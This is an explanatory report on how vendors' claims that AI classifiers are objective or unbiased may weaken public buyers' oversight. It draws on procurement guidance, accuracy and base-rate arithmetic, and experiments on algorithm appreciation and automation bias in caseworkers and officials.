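# How vendors' claims of objectivity affect buyers' oversight of AI classifiers

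## What vendors mean by objective, and what buyers are supposed to check

A classifier is software that assigns a case to a category, such as "likely fraud", or gives it a score that someone then converts into a category. Welfare offices use classifiers to choose whose benefits to investigate, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will offend again. Public agencies usually buy this software from private companies, which often describe it as objective, unbiased, neutral or accurate enough to replace human judgement. This report calls any such description an objectivity claim. Critics of these purchases suspect that the claims, besides helping to win contracts, may make buyers see less need to check the product.

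The consultancy Accenture helped the Dutch city of Rotterdam build a model for ranking welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. An Accenture slide for the city promised "unbiased citizen outcomes". *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions* (2024) quotes a similar description of a job-training tool, whose predictions aimed for "the highest objectivity possible". Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the US Congress in 2018 that Google delivers search results "in a neutral way", one of several such statements that Phillips-Brown collects in *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023).

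Buyers cannot check these claims directly, because none of these phrases refers to a specific quantity. Before Rotterdam could check whether its outcomes were unbiased, someone had to decide what would count as bias.

### Four meanings of "objective"

The word "objective" has more meanings than its users usually notice. In *The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity*, Douglas (2013) distinguishes eight and argues that none can be reduced to another. They all share a rhetorical force, which Douglas puts as "I endorse this and you should too". This helps vendors in a sales pitch, because buyers hear the endorsement whichever meaning the vendor had in mind.

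For someone buying a classifier, four meanings matter:

- the same input always gives the same output;
- no human discretion enters the decision;
- errors fall equally on different groups;
- the output is accurate.

Most conventional classifiers give the same output for the same input, because a trained model is a fixed set of calculations. A claimant's file gets the same score on Monday as on Friday. Caseworkers cannot match that consistency, so vendors who promise it are offering a real advantage, but a classifier can also be consistently wrong.

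Removing human discretion is much harder. Douglas uses the term "procedural objectivity" for a process that gives the same result whoever carries it out, like marking a multiple-choice test with a key. Such a process removes the marker's judgement but keeps that of whoever wrote the test. A scoring rule likewise contains its designers' decisions about which inputs count and where the cut-off lies. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019) lists three choices people make when building any such system: the outcome to predict, the candidate predictors and the training sample. Developers now exercise discretion that caseworkers once had, and claimants are less likely to see it.

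*The Costs of Pretending* disputes the claim, sometimes made by vendors, that a model's score is a person's real probability of fraud, which would mean the designers' choices hardly matter. Nobody can observe that probability. If a tool gives a claimant a 30% risk, the claimant either turns out to have committed fraud or does not, and neither outcome shows that 30% was wrong for that person. The number therefore needs a justification based on the data and modelling choices behind it.

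Calling a system "neutral" raises a related problem. On Phillips-Brown's definition, a system is neutral only if values outside its own aim play no role in how it delivers results. But many aims have several dimensions and no correct way to weigh them. A search engine that aims at relevance must decide whether to rank a detailed page on an obscure hurricane above a short page on a famous one, and for many searches relevance alone does not determine the order. A fraud tool has the same problem if the agency cares about both frequent small frauds and rare large ones. In these cases, some value outside the system's aim has to set the weights. Phillips-Brown concludes that neutrality is in itself neither fair nor unfair, and that it is more useful to ask which values shaped the system.

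Many people would expect an "unbiased" tool to be wrong equally often about different groups. The best-known dispute over this concerns COMPAS, a tool that the US company Northpointe developed to predict reoffending. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, recounts that journalists at ProPublica found COMPAS almost twice as likely to wrongly label Black defendants high-risk as it was white defendants. Even a tool that flags 10% of men and 10% of women can be wrong far more often about the women. To find that out, a buyer needs to know what the investigations of flagged people found, and something about the people the tool did not flag.

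A product can have some of these properties and lack the rest. Suppose a vendor sells a tool that flags every claim whose reference number ends in 7. The same claim always gets the same answer, and no official influences it. If the agency hands out numbers in sequence, honest claimants in every group have the same one-in-ten chance of being falsely flagged. The tool is objective in three of the four senses, but its flags carry no information about fraud. Rotterdam's model, a real example, was a fixed calculation that used caseworkers' subjective comments, including remarks on physical appearance. Braun and colleagues report that the city's own evaluation found it only 50% more accurate than random selection.

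### What an accuracy figure leaves out

Accuracy, one of the four meanings, comes with a number, usually the share of test cases with known answers that the tool gets right. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), warns against relying on this number. The ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023) gives the example of an inbox in which 90% of emails are spam. A filter that labels everything as spam is 90% accurate but lets no genuine email through.

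A buyer needs a few more specific measures. The base rate is the share of cases that are truly positive, here the share of claims that are fraudulent. The false positive rate is the share of truly negative cases that the tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of truly positive cases that it misses. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are truly positive.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 benefit claims, 2% are fraudulent, and a tool correctly classifies 95% of the fraudulent claims and 95% of the honest ones.

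| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 190 | 10 | 200 |
| Honest claims | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 680 | 9,320 | 10,000 |

The vendor can truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, but only 190 of the 680 people it flags have committed fraud, a precision of 28%. An official who opens a flagged file can expect to find an honest claimant about seven times out of ten. A tool that flagged nobody would be right about all 9,800 honest claims, making it 98% accurate.

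The cause is the base rate. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones 49 to 1, so a small error rate among the honest produces more flags than a high success rate among the fraudulent. With base rate *b*, false positive rate *f* and false negative rate *n*, the general formula is:

precision = *b*(1 − *n*) / [*b*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

So the same product, with the same error rates, performs very differently for different buyers. The 2% in the example is roughly realistic. *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026), the annual estimate from Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, puts overpayments due to fraud at 2.2% of benefit spending. This is a share of money, not claims, so it is only a rough guide to the base rate. The figure is 6.8% for Universal Credit, which supports people on low incomes, and rounds to zero for the State Pension. If 6.8% of claims were fraudulent, the tool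 in the table would have a precision of 58%, while among pensioners almost every flag would be false.

The threshold, meaning the score above which the tool flags a case, matters just as much. Suppose that raising it cuts the false positive rate to 1% but makes the tool miss 30% of the frauds. Out of the same 10,000 claims, the tool now flags 140 fraudulent and 98 honest ones, and precision rises to 59%. The agency has spared 392 honest people an investigation and let 50 more frauds through. Whether that is better depends on how bad one thinks each kind of error is, which no calculation can settle. If the buyer never asks about the threshold, the vendor may well have made that judgment for it.

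A single accuracy figure can also hide who bears the errors. Suppose that 1,000 of the 9,800 honest claimants belong to a minority group, and that half of the 490 false flags fall on that group. The group's false positive rate is 24.5%, against 2.8% for everyone else, even though the tool as a whole is still 95% accurate.

The "known answers" are also worth checking, because some depend on judgement. The ICO points out that where the true answer is a matter of opinion, a high score may only show agreement with the people who labelled the test data. Fraud labels can raise the same problem. The DWP separates fraud from a claimant's honest mistake partly by whether there is evidence or "a suspicion of fraudulent intent". Suspicion is an official's judgement, so a tool that scores well against such labels has learned, in part, whom officials suspect.

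### Where a buyer can check

Oversight by the buyer can happen at six points, roughly in the order of a purchase:

1. Asking questions. The buyer asks the vendor how it measured error, on whose cases and at what threshold.
2. Testing. The buyer runs the tool, or has someone else run it, on its own kind of cases before relying on it. The result is a local test.
3. Contract terms. The buyer writes in what it will need later, such as access to data, limits on error rates and notice of updates.
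4. Review of single outputs. An official looks at each flagged case and decides whether to follow the tool.
5. Monitoring. The buyer keeps measuring error after the tool goes live, because claimants and their behaviour change.
6. Ending the contract. The buyer stops using a tool that fails.

Official guidance asks for most of this. The ICO tells organisations that buy AI to "examine and test any claims made by third parties" during procurement, to agree regular reviews of accuracy with the supplier, and to monitor more often where a wrong output would do more harm. This guidance has been under review since a change in the law in June 2025. The ICO's audit toolkit, *Statistical accuracy*, adds a written test plan with a sampling method, documented limits on error and sign-off by senior management. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) instructs federal agencies on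 buying AI in its memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). According to the summary in the Digital Government Hub's *Example Automation + AI Policies, Standards + Guidance*, the memorandum covers purchases from market research to contract closeout and includes protections against vendor lock-in. Lock-in matters for oversight because a buyer that cannot afford to switch vendors can do little with evidence that a classifier performs badly.

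Asking the vendor takes the least effort of the six, but it often yields little, and the answers are still the vendor's own claims. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studied the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions that a coalition of US state and local governments puts to vendors. Of 39 completed forms, 21 contained no performance results. Others contained phrases such as "high accuracy", or figures from internal tests on data that the vendor did not describe.

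Lawmakers have relied heavily on human review of individual outputs. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for such review and found that most research indicates people cannot reliably do what the policies ask. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite contrary evidence or to miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Green fears that human review gives agencies a false sense of security. He would instead require them to justify a tool in writing, with evidence, and win public approval before using it. If he is right, oversight depends mostly on the checks made before the first live decision, which are also the checks closest to the vendor's sales pitch.

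### From claim to missed errors

The suspicion about objectivity claims assumes a series of causes and effects, any of which might not happen. A vendor calls its product objective, and the buyer's staff come to believe that it makes few errors or that its errors are fair. They then question, test or override it less, so errors that a check would have caught affect the people being classified.

An experiment could test whether the claim produces the belief by giving comparable officials the same tool under different descriptions and asking how often they expect it to be wrong. If those who read "objective" expect fewer errors, the claim has affected their expectations. If the answers match, it has not, and one plausible reason is that the officials already held the belief. Green notes that governments adopt algorithms partly to replace biased human decisions with "objective" ones. A buyer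 who was already looking for objectivity may pick the vendor who uses the word. The experiment matters because this would look the same as persuasion in purchasing records.

The person in the agency who sees the vendor's slide is often not the person who reviews the flags. The vendor's claim can then affect the review of single outputs only if it reaches the reviewer through training material, a manager's instructions or the wording on the screen. Evidence that procurement officers believe a vendor is therefore weak evidence about caseworkers, and vice versa.

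Showing that belief in a tool's objectivity leads buyers to check less requires evidence of what they do, such as the questions they send, the tests they commission and the recommendations they override. An official may say that a tool is trustworthy and check it anyway. It is harder to account for the other reasons buyers fail to check. In interviews by Kuehnert and colleagues, both vendors and agency staff acknowledged that agencies may lack the expertise or capacity to interpret detailed technical answers. One public official did not want to "get technical" about how a product works and cared only whether it solved the problem. If agencies with plenty of expertise and agencies with none both check less after hearing an objectivity claim, belief is probably part of the cause. If sceptical agencies without a statistician check just as little as trusting ones, skill and staffing explain more,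 and stricter rules on advertising would change little.

Some claims may even increase checking. A buyer can test the claim "Our tool has a false positive rate of 5%", and a bad result would embarrass the vendor. The phrase "unbiased citizen outcomes" contains nothing comparable to test. An experiment that combined the two kinds of claim could find no average effect even if one increased checking and the other reduced it.

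Whether fewer checks lead to more harm depends on which checks are dropped. If, as Green's reading of the research suggests, reviewers rarely catch the tool's mistakes, an agency that cuts back on case-by-case review loses less protection than one would think. Skipping a test on the buyer's own cases can do more harm. In the example above, checking a modest sample of flagged claims would have shown that most were honest. Evidence of such harm would be an error that came to light late, in an audit, a court case or a newspaper, and that a test on the buyer's own cases would have exposed before the tool went live.

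## What experiments show about calling an algorithm objective

The most relevant experiments tested members of the public, mostly people paid to do small tasks online. None varied a vendor's pitch to a purchasing team. Most varied a description of the task, an accuracy figure or the label "algorithm", and measured how much people trusted or followed the algorithm.

### When the task sounds objective

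The word "objective" itself appeared in research on advertising. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) summarise six experiments with over 56,000 participants, nearly all of whom saw an online advert. One experiment used four Facebook adverts offering dating or financial advice from a human or an algorithm. For dating advice, 2.1% of people clicked on the human's advert and 0.5% on the algorithm's. For financial advice, the rates were 1.8% and 1.6%. Castelo and colleagues explain that people see finance as a matter of measurable facts, which they expect algorithms to handle well, and dating as a matter of intuition.

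Describing a task as objective can make people more willing to use an algorithm for it. In one test, two adverts offered algorithmic dating advice, and the one that added that "using objective, quantifiable data is the best way to choose who to date" drew more clicks, according to Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a summary of the research. In another experiment, people forecast a stock index with an algorithm's help. Those who read that feelings and intuition drive share prices relied on the algorithm a little over half as much as those who read that objective indicators do. This difference disappeared among participants who had also read that algorithms can make art and understand emotions.

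This is evidence that objectivity language works, but the advert called the data objective and did not claim that the algorithm was unbiased or rarely wrong. A vendor who presents fraud detection as a matter of data rather than a caseworker's hunch is doing what the advert did, but Castelo and colleagues did not test claims about the product itself, such as a promise of "unbiased citizen outcomes". Clicking on an advert is also closer to asking for a brochure than to signing a contract, and some of those who clicked may have gone on to read critically.

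Castelo and colleagues use their results to advise marketers, which makes the advice relevant to buyers too. Their most obvious suggestion is to show people evidence that the algorithm works. They warn that this may not convince people when a task seems subjective, and one of the remedies they recommend is to make the task seem more objective. The framing is therefore most useful to a seller when evidence has not persuaded the customer.

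People also have views about how objective algorithms are before they hear from any vendor. Pethig and Kroenung (2022), in *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?*, ran three studies with 1,107 participants, who said whether they would rather have an algorithm or a human evaluate them. The human was a man for some participants and a woman for others. Among 76 unemployed women choosing who should assess their job prospects, with a small bonus at stake, 66% preferred the algorithm to a man, but only 39% preferred it to a woman. In an imaginary job application, with 164 women, the figures were 46% and 25%. This second result is somewhat less certain because the original sample of 119 women showed a 13-point gap that chance could easily explain, and the researchers then recruited more people.

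Pethig and Kroenung asked 288 women to rate the objectivity of both evaluators on an 11-point scale, to test whether perceived objectivity explained their preferences. On average, the women rated the algorithm 0.60 points more objective than a male manager and 0.27 points less objective than a female one. The difference between these two results narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.061), and so does the test of whether it explains the women's preferences. Rating the algorithm as relatively more objective was strongly associated with wanting it more. But the women gave these ratings after stating their preference, so some may have been justifying their choice.

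Most people in the two hypothetical scenarios still leaned towards a human. In the job application scenario, only 33% of all participants picked the algorithm. The studies suggest that an algorithm looks objective when people compare it with a human they distrust. If that is right, a vendor might gain as much by emphasizing caseworkers' prejudices as by praising its own software, and nobody could check a claim about caseworkers by testing the software.

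### When the claim is a number

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested the effect of accuracy figures more directly in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They showed 1,994 people the details of forty real speed dates. For each date, participants predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their answer. One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The other groups read that it had been right in 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases. Everyone saw the same predictions, 80% of which were correct.

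All four figures were true. The researchers had built four models that achieved these scores on 500 other daters but made identical predictions on the forty dates in the experiment. A vendor's figure can likewise be true for one set of cases and a poor guide to performance on the next.

When participants initially disagreed with the model, they switched to its answer more often if they had read a figure of 90% or 95%. Those who had read no figure behaved much like those who had read 60% or 70%. The stated figure accounted for 6.1% of the variation in how often people switched, a modest effect, though it came from a single sentence and a reminder beside each prediction. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no detectable difference.

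Halfway through, participants saw a screen showing their own accuracy so far and the model's. After that, the stated figure accounted for only 1.4% of the variation in switching, which means the typical gap between groups roughly halved. A gap remained even though everyone now had the same direct evidence that the model was right 80% of the time.

Seeing a model perform poorly weakens the effect of a high accuracy claim but doesn't always remove it. In a follow-up with 757 people, Yin and colleagues compared stated accuracies of 60% and 90%. The higher claim kept its advantage when participants then saw the model get everything right, but the advantage was no longer detectable when they saw it get only 55% right. A final experiment, with 1,042 people, used a wider gap between the claims, 50% and 90%, and this time the stated accuracy still had an effect after participants saw the model score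 55%.

In an exploratory analysis, people seemed to compare the model's measured accuracy with their own and to trust it more if it had done better, except when it fell far short of its stated accuracy. Exaggerating accuracy may therefore reduce trust, but only if someone measures it. In the experiment, the researchers did so at no cost to the participants, whereas an agency has to pay for its own local test.

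*In AI We Trust?* (2019) reports a study in which online participants rated their trust in decision processes described in short scenarios. Ratings rose when the scenario included information about how the developers had trained and tested the model. If including such information is enough to raise trust, a vendor could gain trust that its test results don't justify just by describing how it tested.

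### Before and after a visible error

Some researchers have tested the bare label "algorithm", with no praise attached. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, measured how far people move towards a piece of advice. Participants make an estimate, read the advice and estimate again:

weight on advice = (second estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

In one experiment, 202 people guessed how heavy a person was from a photograph, and all of them then received the same advice. A person who first guesses 143 pounds, reads advice of 163 and settles on 153 has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave the advice a weight of 0.45 when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm and 0.30 when it was labeled as coming from other people. People also gave more weight to advice labeled as algorithmic when forecasting song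 rankings (0.37 against 0.21) and romantic attraction (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers wrongly expected people to give human advice more weight.

Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, found a similar effect in three experiments in which 1,500 people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. In the first experiment, participants gave advice about 11 percentage points more weight when it was described as algorithmic, and about 4 points more on top of that when the photograph was hard to judge. Participants who received algorithmic advice also spent slightly less time on their own initial guesses in later rounds. Of these results, this one comes closest to suggesting that people check less, but the statistical evidence for it is weak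 (p = 0.045).

The best-known contrary evidence comes from Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). In their experiments, people made forecasts, such as how well MBA applicants would perform, and chose whether to rely on an algorithm or a human. After seeing the algorithm make mistakes, people became less willing to choose it, even though it was more accurate on average than the human. They were more forgiving of human mistakes.

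A University of Toronto study examined what happens when the errors are unfair. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 people ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay. For some participants the predictions came from a "credit analyst", for others from a "statistical model". Four of the ten predictions were wrong, each forecasting that a good borrower would default. The errors fell equally on men and women in one version and only on women in the other. Participants learned the true outcome after each case.

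Before the first error, participants rated the analyst and the model about equally. After it, they rated the model lower on performance, fairness and trustworthiness, by 0.34 to 0.40 standard deviations, conventionally a small to medium difference. When the errors fell only on women, the model's fairness rating dropped 0.43 standard deviations more than the analyst's after the first error, and its performance rating dropped 0.71 more. When the errors fell on both sexes, the two assessors' ratings dropped by statistically similar amounts. These sizes are rough because each of the four groups had only about 45 people. Two people who had seen the analyst turn down every creditworthy woman described the analyst as fair.

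An algorithm may therefore lose its reputation for objectivity easily. But the bias in this experiment was extremely obvious, and participants saw the correct answer after every case. Agencies rarely get such complete feedback, especially about people their classifier did not flag.

### How both sets of results can hold

Most of the apparent conflict comes from whether participants had seen the algorithm perform. Logg and colleagues measured reliance on algorithms whose performance participants had not seen. They point out that even in the experiments by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, people who had seen no performance data either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. People tend to trust an algorithm at first and lose that trust when they see it make mistakes.

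Bogert and colleagues found both tendencies in one experiment, in which they made half of the advice 100% too high. People gave bad advice about 11 points less weight than good advice when it came from a crowd, and more than 14 points less when it came from an algorithm. This extra penalty was smaller than the advantage of about 6 points that the algorithm label had brought, so people still gave the algorithm's bad advice no less weight than the crowd's.

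People's willingness to rely on an algorithm also depends on whose judgement it is compared with. When Logg and colleagues let people stake a bonus on an estimate, 88% chose the algorithm's over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. A manager who buys a classifier is mostly comparing it with other people's judgement, while a caseworker who receives its flags is comparing it with their own. From these figures, one would expect the manager to be more enthusiastic about the classifier.

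Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, offers a formal model that helps here. Someone judging a piece of work combines a prior expectation of its quality with whatever evidence the work itself provides, and gives more weight to whichever is more reliable. Let *p* be the reliability of the prior expectation and *e* that of the evidence (each is one divided by a variance). Then:

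aversion to the algorithm = [*p* / (*p* + *e*)] × (expected human quality − expected algorithm quality) + extra dislike of using an algorithm

As the evidence improves, *e* grows and the expectations term shrinks towards zero, leaving only the dislike, which is unrelated to quality.

The same arithmetic applies to a sales pitch. Suppose a pitch raises a buyer's expectation of a tool's precision from 50% to 80%. If the buyer has no other evidence, its estimate is still 30 points higher when it decides whether to buy. If it runs a local test three times as reliable as its prior expectation, the pitch raises its final estimate by only a quarter of that, or 7.5 points. Yin and colleagues saw roughly this pattern when feedback shrank the effect of the stated figure without removing it. The model is less able to explain the Toronto results, where people rated the analyst and the algorithm equally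 and saw the same errors, but then drew different conclusions. Mok and colleagues suggest that people may expect humans to make biased mistakes.

Antoniou's own experiment could not confirm that better evidence reduces aversion, because participants showed no aversion. In March 2025, 349 people in Britain judged whether answers to five economics questions were correct. Some read that economists had written the answers, some that AI chatbots had, and some read nothing about the source. Approval (answers judged correct minus answers judged incorrect) hardly differed between answers attributed to economists and those attributed to chatbots, whether the questions had clear mathematical answers or called for judgement. This is weak evidence that no difference exists, because the experiment had only about a 52% chance of detecting a small-to-moderate effect on the judgement questions, and because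 Antoniou counted any difference smaller than 1.5 points on the mathematical ones as negligible, on a scale from −5 to +5.

One of its less prominent results may matter more to buyers. On the mathematical questions, participants approved more of answers with a named source, and naming a chatbot raised approval about as much as naming an economist (1.16 points against 1.04). Changing one verdict moves the score by two points, so each gain equals about half a changed verdict per five answers. The comparison group had only 38 people, but it looks as though any attribution may lend an answer some authority.

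### From online participants to a purchasing team

A purchasing team resembles these participants in that it usually has to judge a product before seeing it work on the agency's own cases, the stage at which stated accuracy had its largest effect. It is therefore reasonable to expect numerical claims to have some influence on buyers in the same direction. The evidence is weaker for words such as "unbiased", because it comes from an advert about dating data and from beliefs participants already held.

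Expertise could reduce the effect. Logg and colleagues compared 301 online participants with 70 people who worked in US national security, many of whom made forecasts as part of their jobs. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source and did not share the public's preference for algorithmic advice. But they also ignored good advice, and were less accurate than the public when the advice came from an algorithm. Buyers can dismiss a tool as easily as they can trust it, without testing it in either case. Procurement officers, whose expertise is in contracts, may also know no more than the public about error rates.

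The setting also differs. Much less is at stake in a ten-cent bonus than in a public contract, and Yin and colleagues caution that higher stakes might change their results. Purchasing teams have several members, written criteria and often a lawyer. One sceptic on the team could insist on a test, or every member could assume that somebody else has arranged one. These experiments don't show which is more likely.

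The largest gap in these experiments is that participants had no chance to ask for more evidence. The researchers measured clicks, ratings, choices and changed answers. Greater trust was also not always a mistake. The advice in the photograph experiment was one pound away from the truth, so the people who followed it most closely made the best estimates.

An experiment could fill this gap by recording whether procurement officials request a trial on their own cases. Suppose that 60% would request one if the bid contained no objectivity claim, and 45% if it did. The experiment would need about 170 officials in each group, or 340 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. It is hard to recruit that many busy specialists. Logg and colleagues had hoped for as many as 100 national security professionals, but stopped at 70 after several days without a new participant.

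## What reviewers do with a classifier's output

Caseworkers usually first see a classifier after someone else has bought it. A flag or score appears beside a claimant's name, and the caseworker decides what to do about it.

Automation bias can lead the caseworker into two kinds of error. The caseworker makes a commission error if they investigate someone for fraud because the tool flagged the claim, even though the payslips are all in order, and an omission error if they overlook a forged payslip because the claim had a low score. Handling flagged cases better does not reduce omission errors if nobody opens the unflagged files.

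### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In 1999 the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published a study of cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) calls it the first direct comparison of the two. Eighty students used a simple simulator, where they had to keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their plane passed a marker on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. The researchers told this half that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map never did.

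Over 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong instruction for another six. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka found that students with the aid missed 41% of the events for which it gave no alert, while students without it missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to an average of 88.7 events, against 83.7 for the students without it. Skitka's averages imply that the aid's correct prompts added about 11.2 correct responses, while its missing alerts reduced the total by 2.3 and its wrong instructions by 3.9. If people went on behaving the same way, an aid that failed on more than about a fifth of events would do more harm than good. Buyers therefore need to know a tool's error rate on their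 own cases, even if they plan to have a person check every output.

The students relied heavily on the aid even though they underestimated it, guessing on average that it had announced 81% of events when the true figure was 94%. Reviewers may therefore miss errors even when no vendor has persuaded them that a tool is excellent. They may follow a tool they consider mediocre simply because checking takes effort. Students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" for watching the instruments made more errors (the correlations were 0.44 with missed events and 0.66 with wrong instructions followed). Students who believed that the aid improved their accuracy also made more errors. But only 39 students answered these questions, and they did so after the task.

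Skitka then tested four remedies on another 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. Three had no detectable effect on either kind of error: adding a second person, showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction, and telling people during training that they must verify. Training that explained the two kinds of error reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.8 out of six to 2.6, but they missed just as many unannounced events. An agency should not assume that a second reviewer or an on-screen reminder will reduce errors.

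Professional training may not stop people from acting on an automated warning alone either. Aviation Today describes a simulation in which airline-style displays gave pilots a false engine-fire warning. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, though they said afterwards that this warning alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that complex tasks and time pressure can increase overreliance on automation. Users' experience and confidence in their own decisions also affect it, they report, and being accountable to others reduces it. A fraud team with a large backlog is at least under time pressure.

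### Dutch citizens and officials

The students in the simulator had to look away from the aid to discover its mistakes. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) reports three experiments in which the contrary evidence appeared beside the score. People in the Netherlands imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. Some read that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, but all read that the scores were 95% accurate.

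If people defer to algorithms in particular, participants who thought an algorithm produced the score should have dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher more often. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow algorithmic advice more readily when it fits their existing beliefs or stereotypes (selective adherence). In the second and third studies, the lowest-scoring teacher had a Dutch surname for some participants and a common Moroccan one, El Amrani, for others. The table shows how many participants dismissed the lowest-scoring teacher. The surname columns include only participants of Dutch descent.

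| Study | Participants | Score from algorithm | Score from consultants | Dutch surname | Moroccan surname |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (February 2020) | 605 citizens | 11.5% | 11.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 2 (March 2020) | 904 citizens | 10.8% | 9.5% | 8.6% | 12.3% |
| 3 (February 2021) | 1,345 civil servants | 4.8% | 8.6% | 8.3% | 5.0% |

None of the studies found automation bias. In the first two, participants followed the algorithm and the consultants at rates whose differences could easily be due to chance. The civil servants followed the algorithm significantly less often than they followed the consultants. In every group, more than three-quarters of participants overrode the score and dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation.

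The second study did find selective adherence, but the evidence is fairly thin. The gap between the two surnames is statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.042, against 0.083 in a two-sided one), although the researchers had predicted its direction in advance. Most of the gap came from people who thought that consultants had produced the score. Among them, the Moroccan surname raised the dismissal rate from 6.2% to 12.9%. Among people who thought an algorithm had produced it, the rate rose from 10.6% to 11.6%, so the evidence for algorithms alone is a difference of one percentage point. The study was too small to show that the two rises differ, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc conclude that selective adherence affects both kinds of advice.

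Judges in Kentucky tended to accept low risk scores for white defendants but override similar scores for Black defendants, according to research by Stevenson that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite. In experiments by Green and Chen, members of the public followed an algorithm more closely when it predicted high risk for a Black defendant or low risk for a white one. If users behave like this, even a tool that treats both groups equally could lead to unequal decisions, and a vendor's promise of "unbiased" outputs would not cover that.

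By contrast, the civil servants in the third study were less likely to dismiss the teacher with the Moroccan surname. They answered the survey a few weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. The tax authorities had used an algorithm that considered nationality when selecting benefit applications for checks, and officials had wrongly accused many families, most of them with dual nationality, of fraud. When asked for an example of a public body using an algorithm, a third of all participants mentioned this case.

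Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the scandal had made officials wary of both algorithms and discrimination. Their data offer some support. Among the 498 civil servants who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, the gap between the algorithm and the consultants was small enough to be chance (6.9% against 8.8%). Officials answering a survey from a government-linked panel may also have wanted to appear unprejudiced, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc consider plausible but less likely. It is hard to be sure, because nobody had run the same survey on civil servants before the scandal.

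Automation bias may have appeared in the simulator but not on the imaginary school board because aviation has long used reliable automation, which people have learned to trust, as Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out. They warn that officials could become more deferential as they get used to tools that usually work. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) describes a similar pattern in his own experiments with AI assistance. People came to rely more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and were then worse at spotting even obvious mistakes. The article gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear.

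Another experiment by Skitka suggests that the layout of the evidence also matters. Seventy students imagined flying a plane whose computer and gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. They read how reliable each source was and made 18 choices. On average they showed no preference for the computer, and they mostly followed the more reliable source. Skitka infers that the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions because they didn't check the gauges, rather than because they checked them and trusted the aid more. The school board members also had both pieces of evidence in one table. A caseworker who must open several databases to find evidence against a flag is more like the students in the simulator.

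### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how professionals respond to wrong scores in real cases. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool to help hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool displays a risk score from 1 to 20. If it predicts an especially high risk that the authorities will have to remove a child from home, it labels the case a "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

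For some time, the software gave the tool wrong inputs, often a zero where the family's record had another value, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with workers' decisions, using data on about 11,800 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers clearly took the tool into account. Among cases that qualified for the mandatory label under the recalculated scores, they investigated 58% before they had the tool and 71% afterward. The share of all reports they investigated stayed at about 45%.

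Workers were good at noticing when a score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose recalculated score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers who then visited the families opened a case for more than half of the reports that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the others. The second result matters because the recalculated score is only a prediction, and agreement with it doesn't prove that a worker was right.

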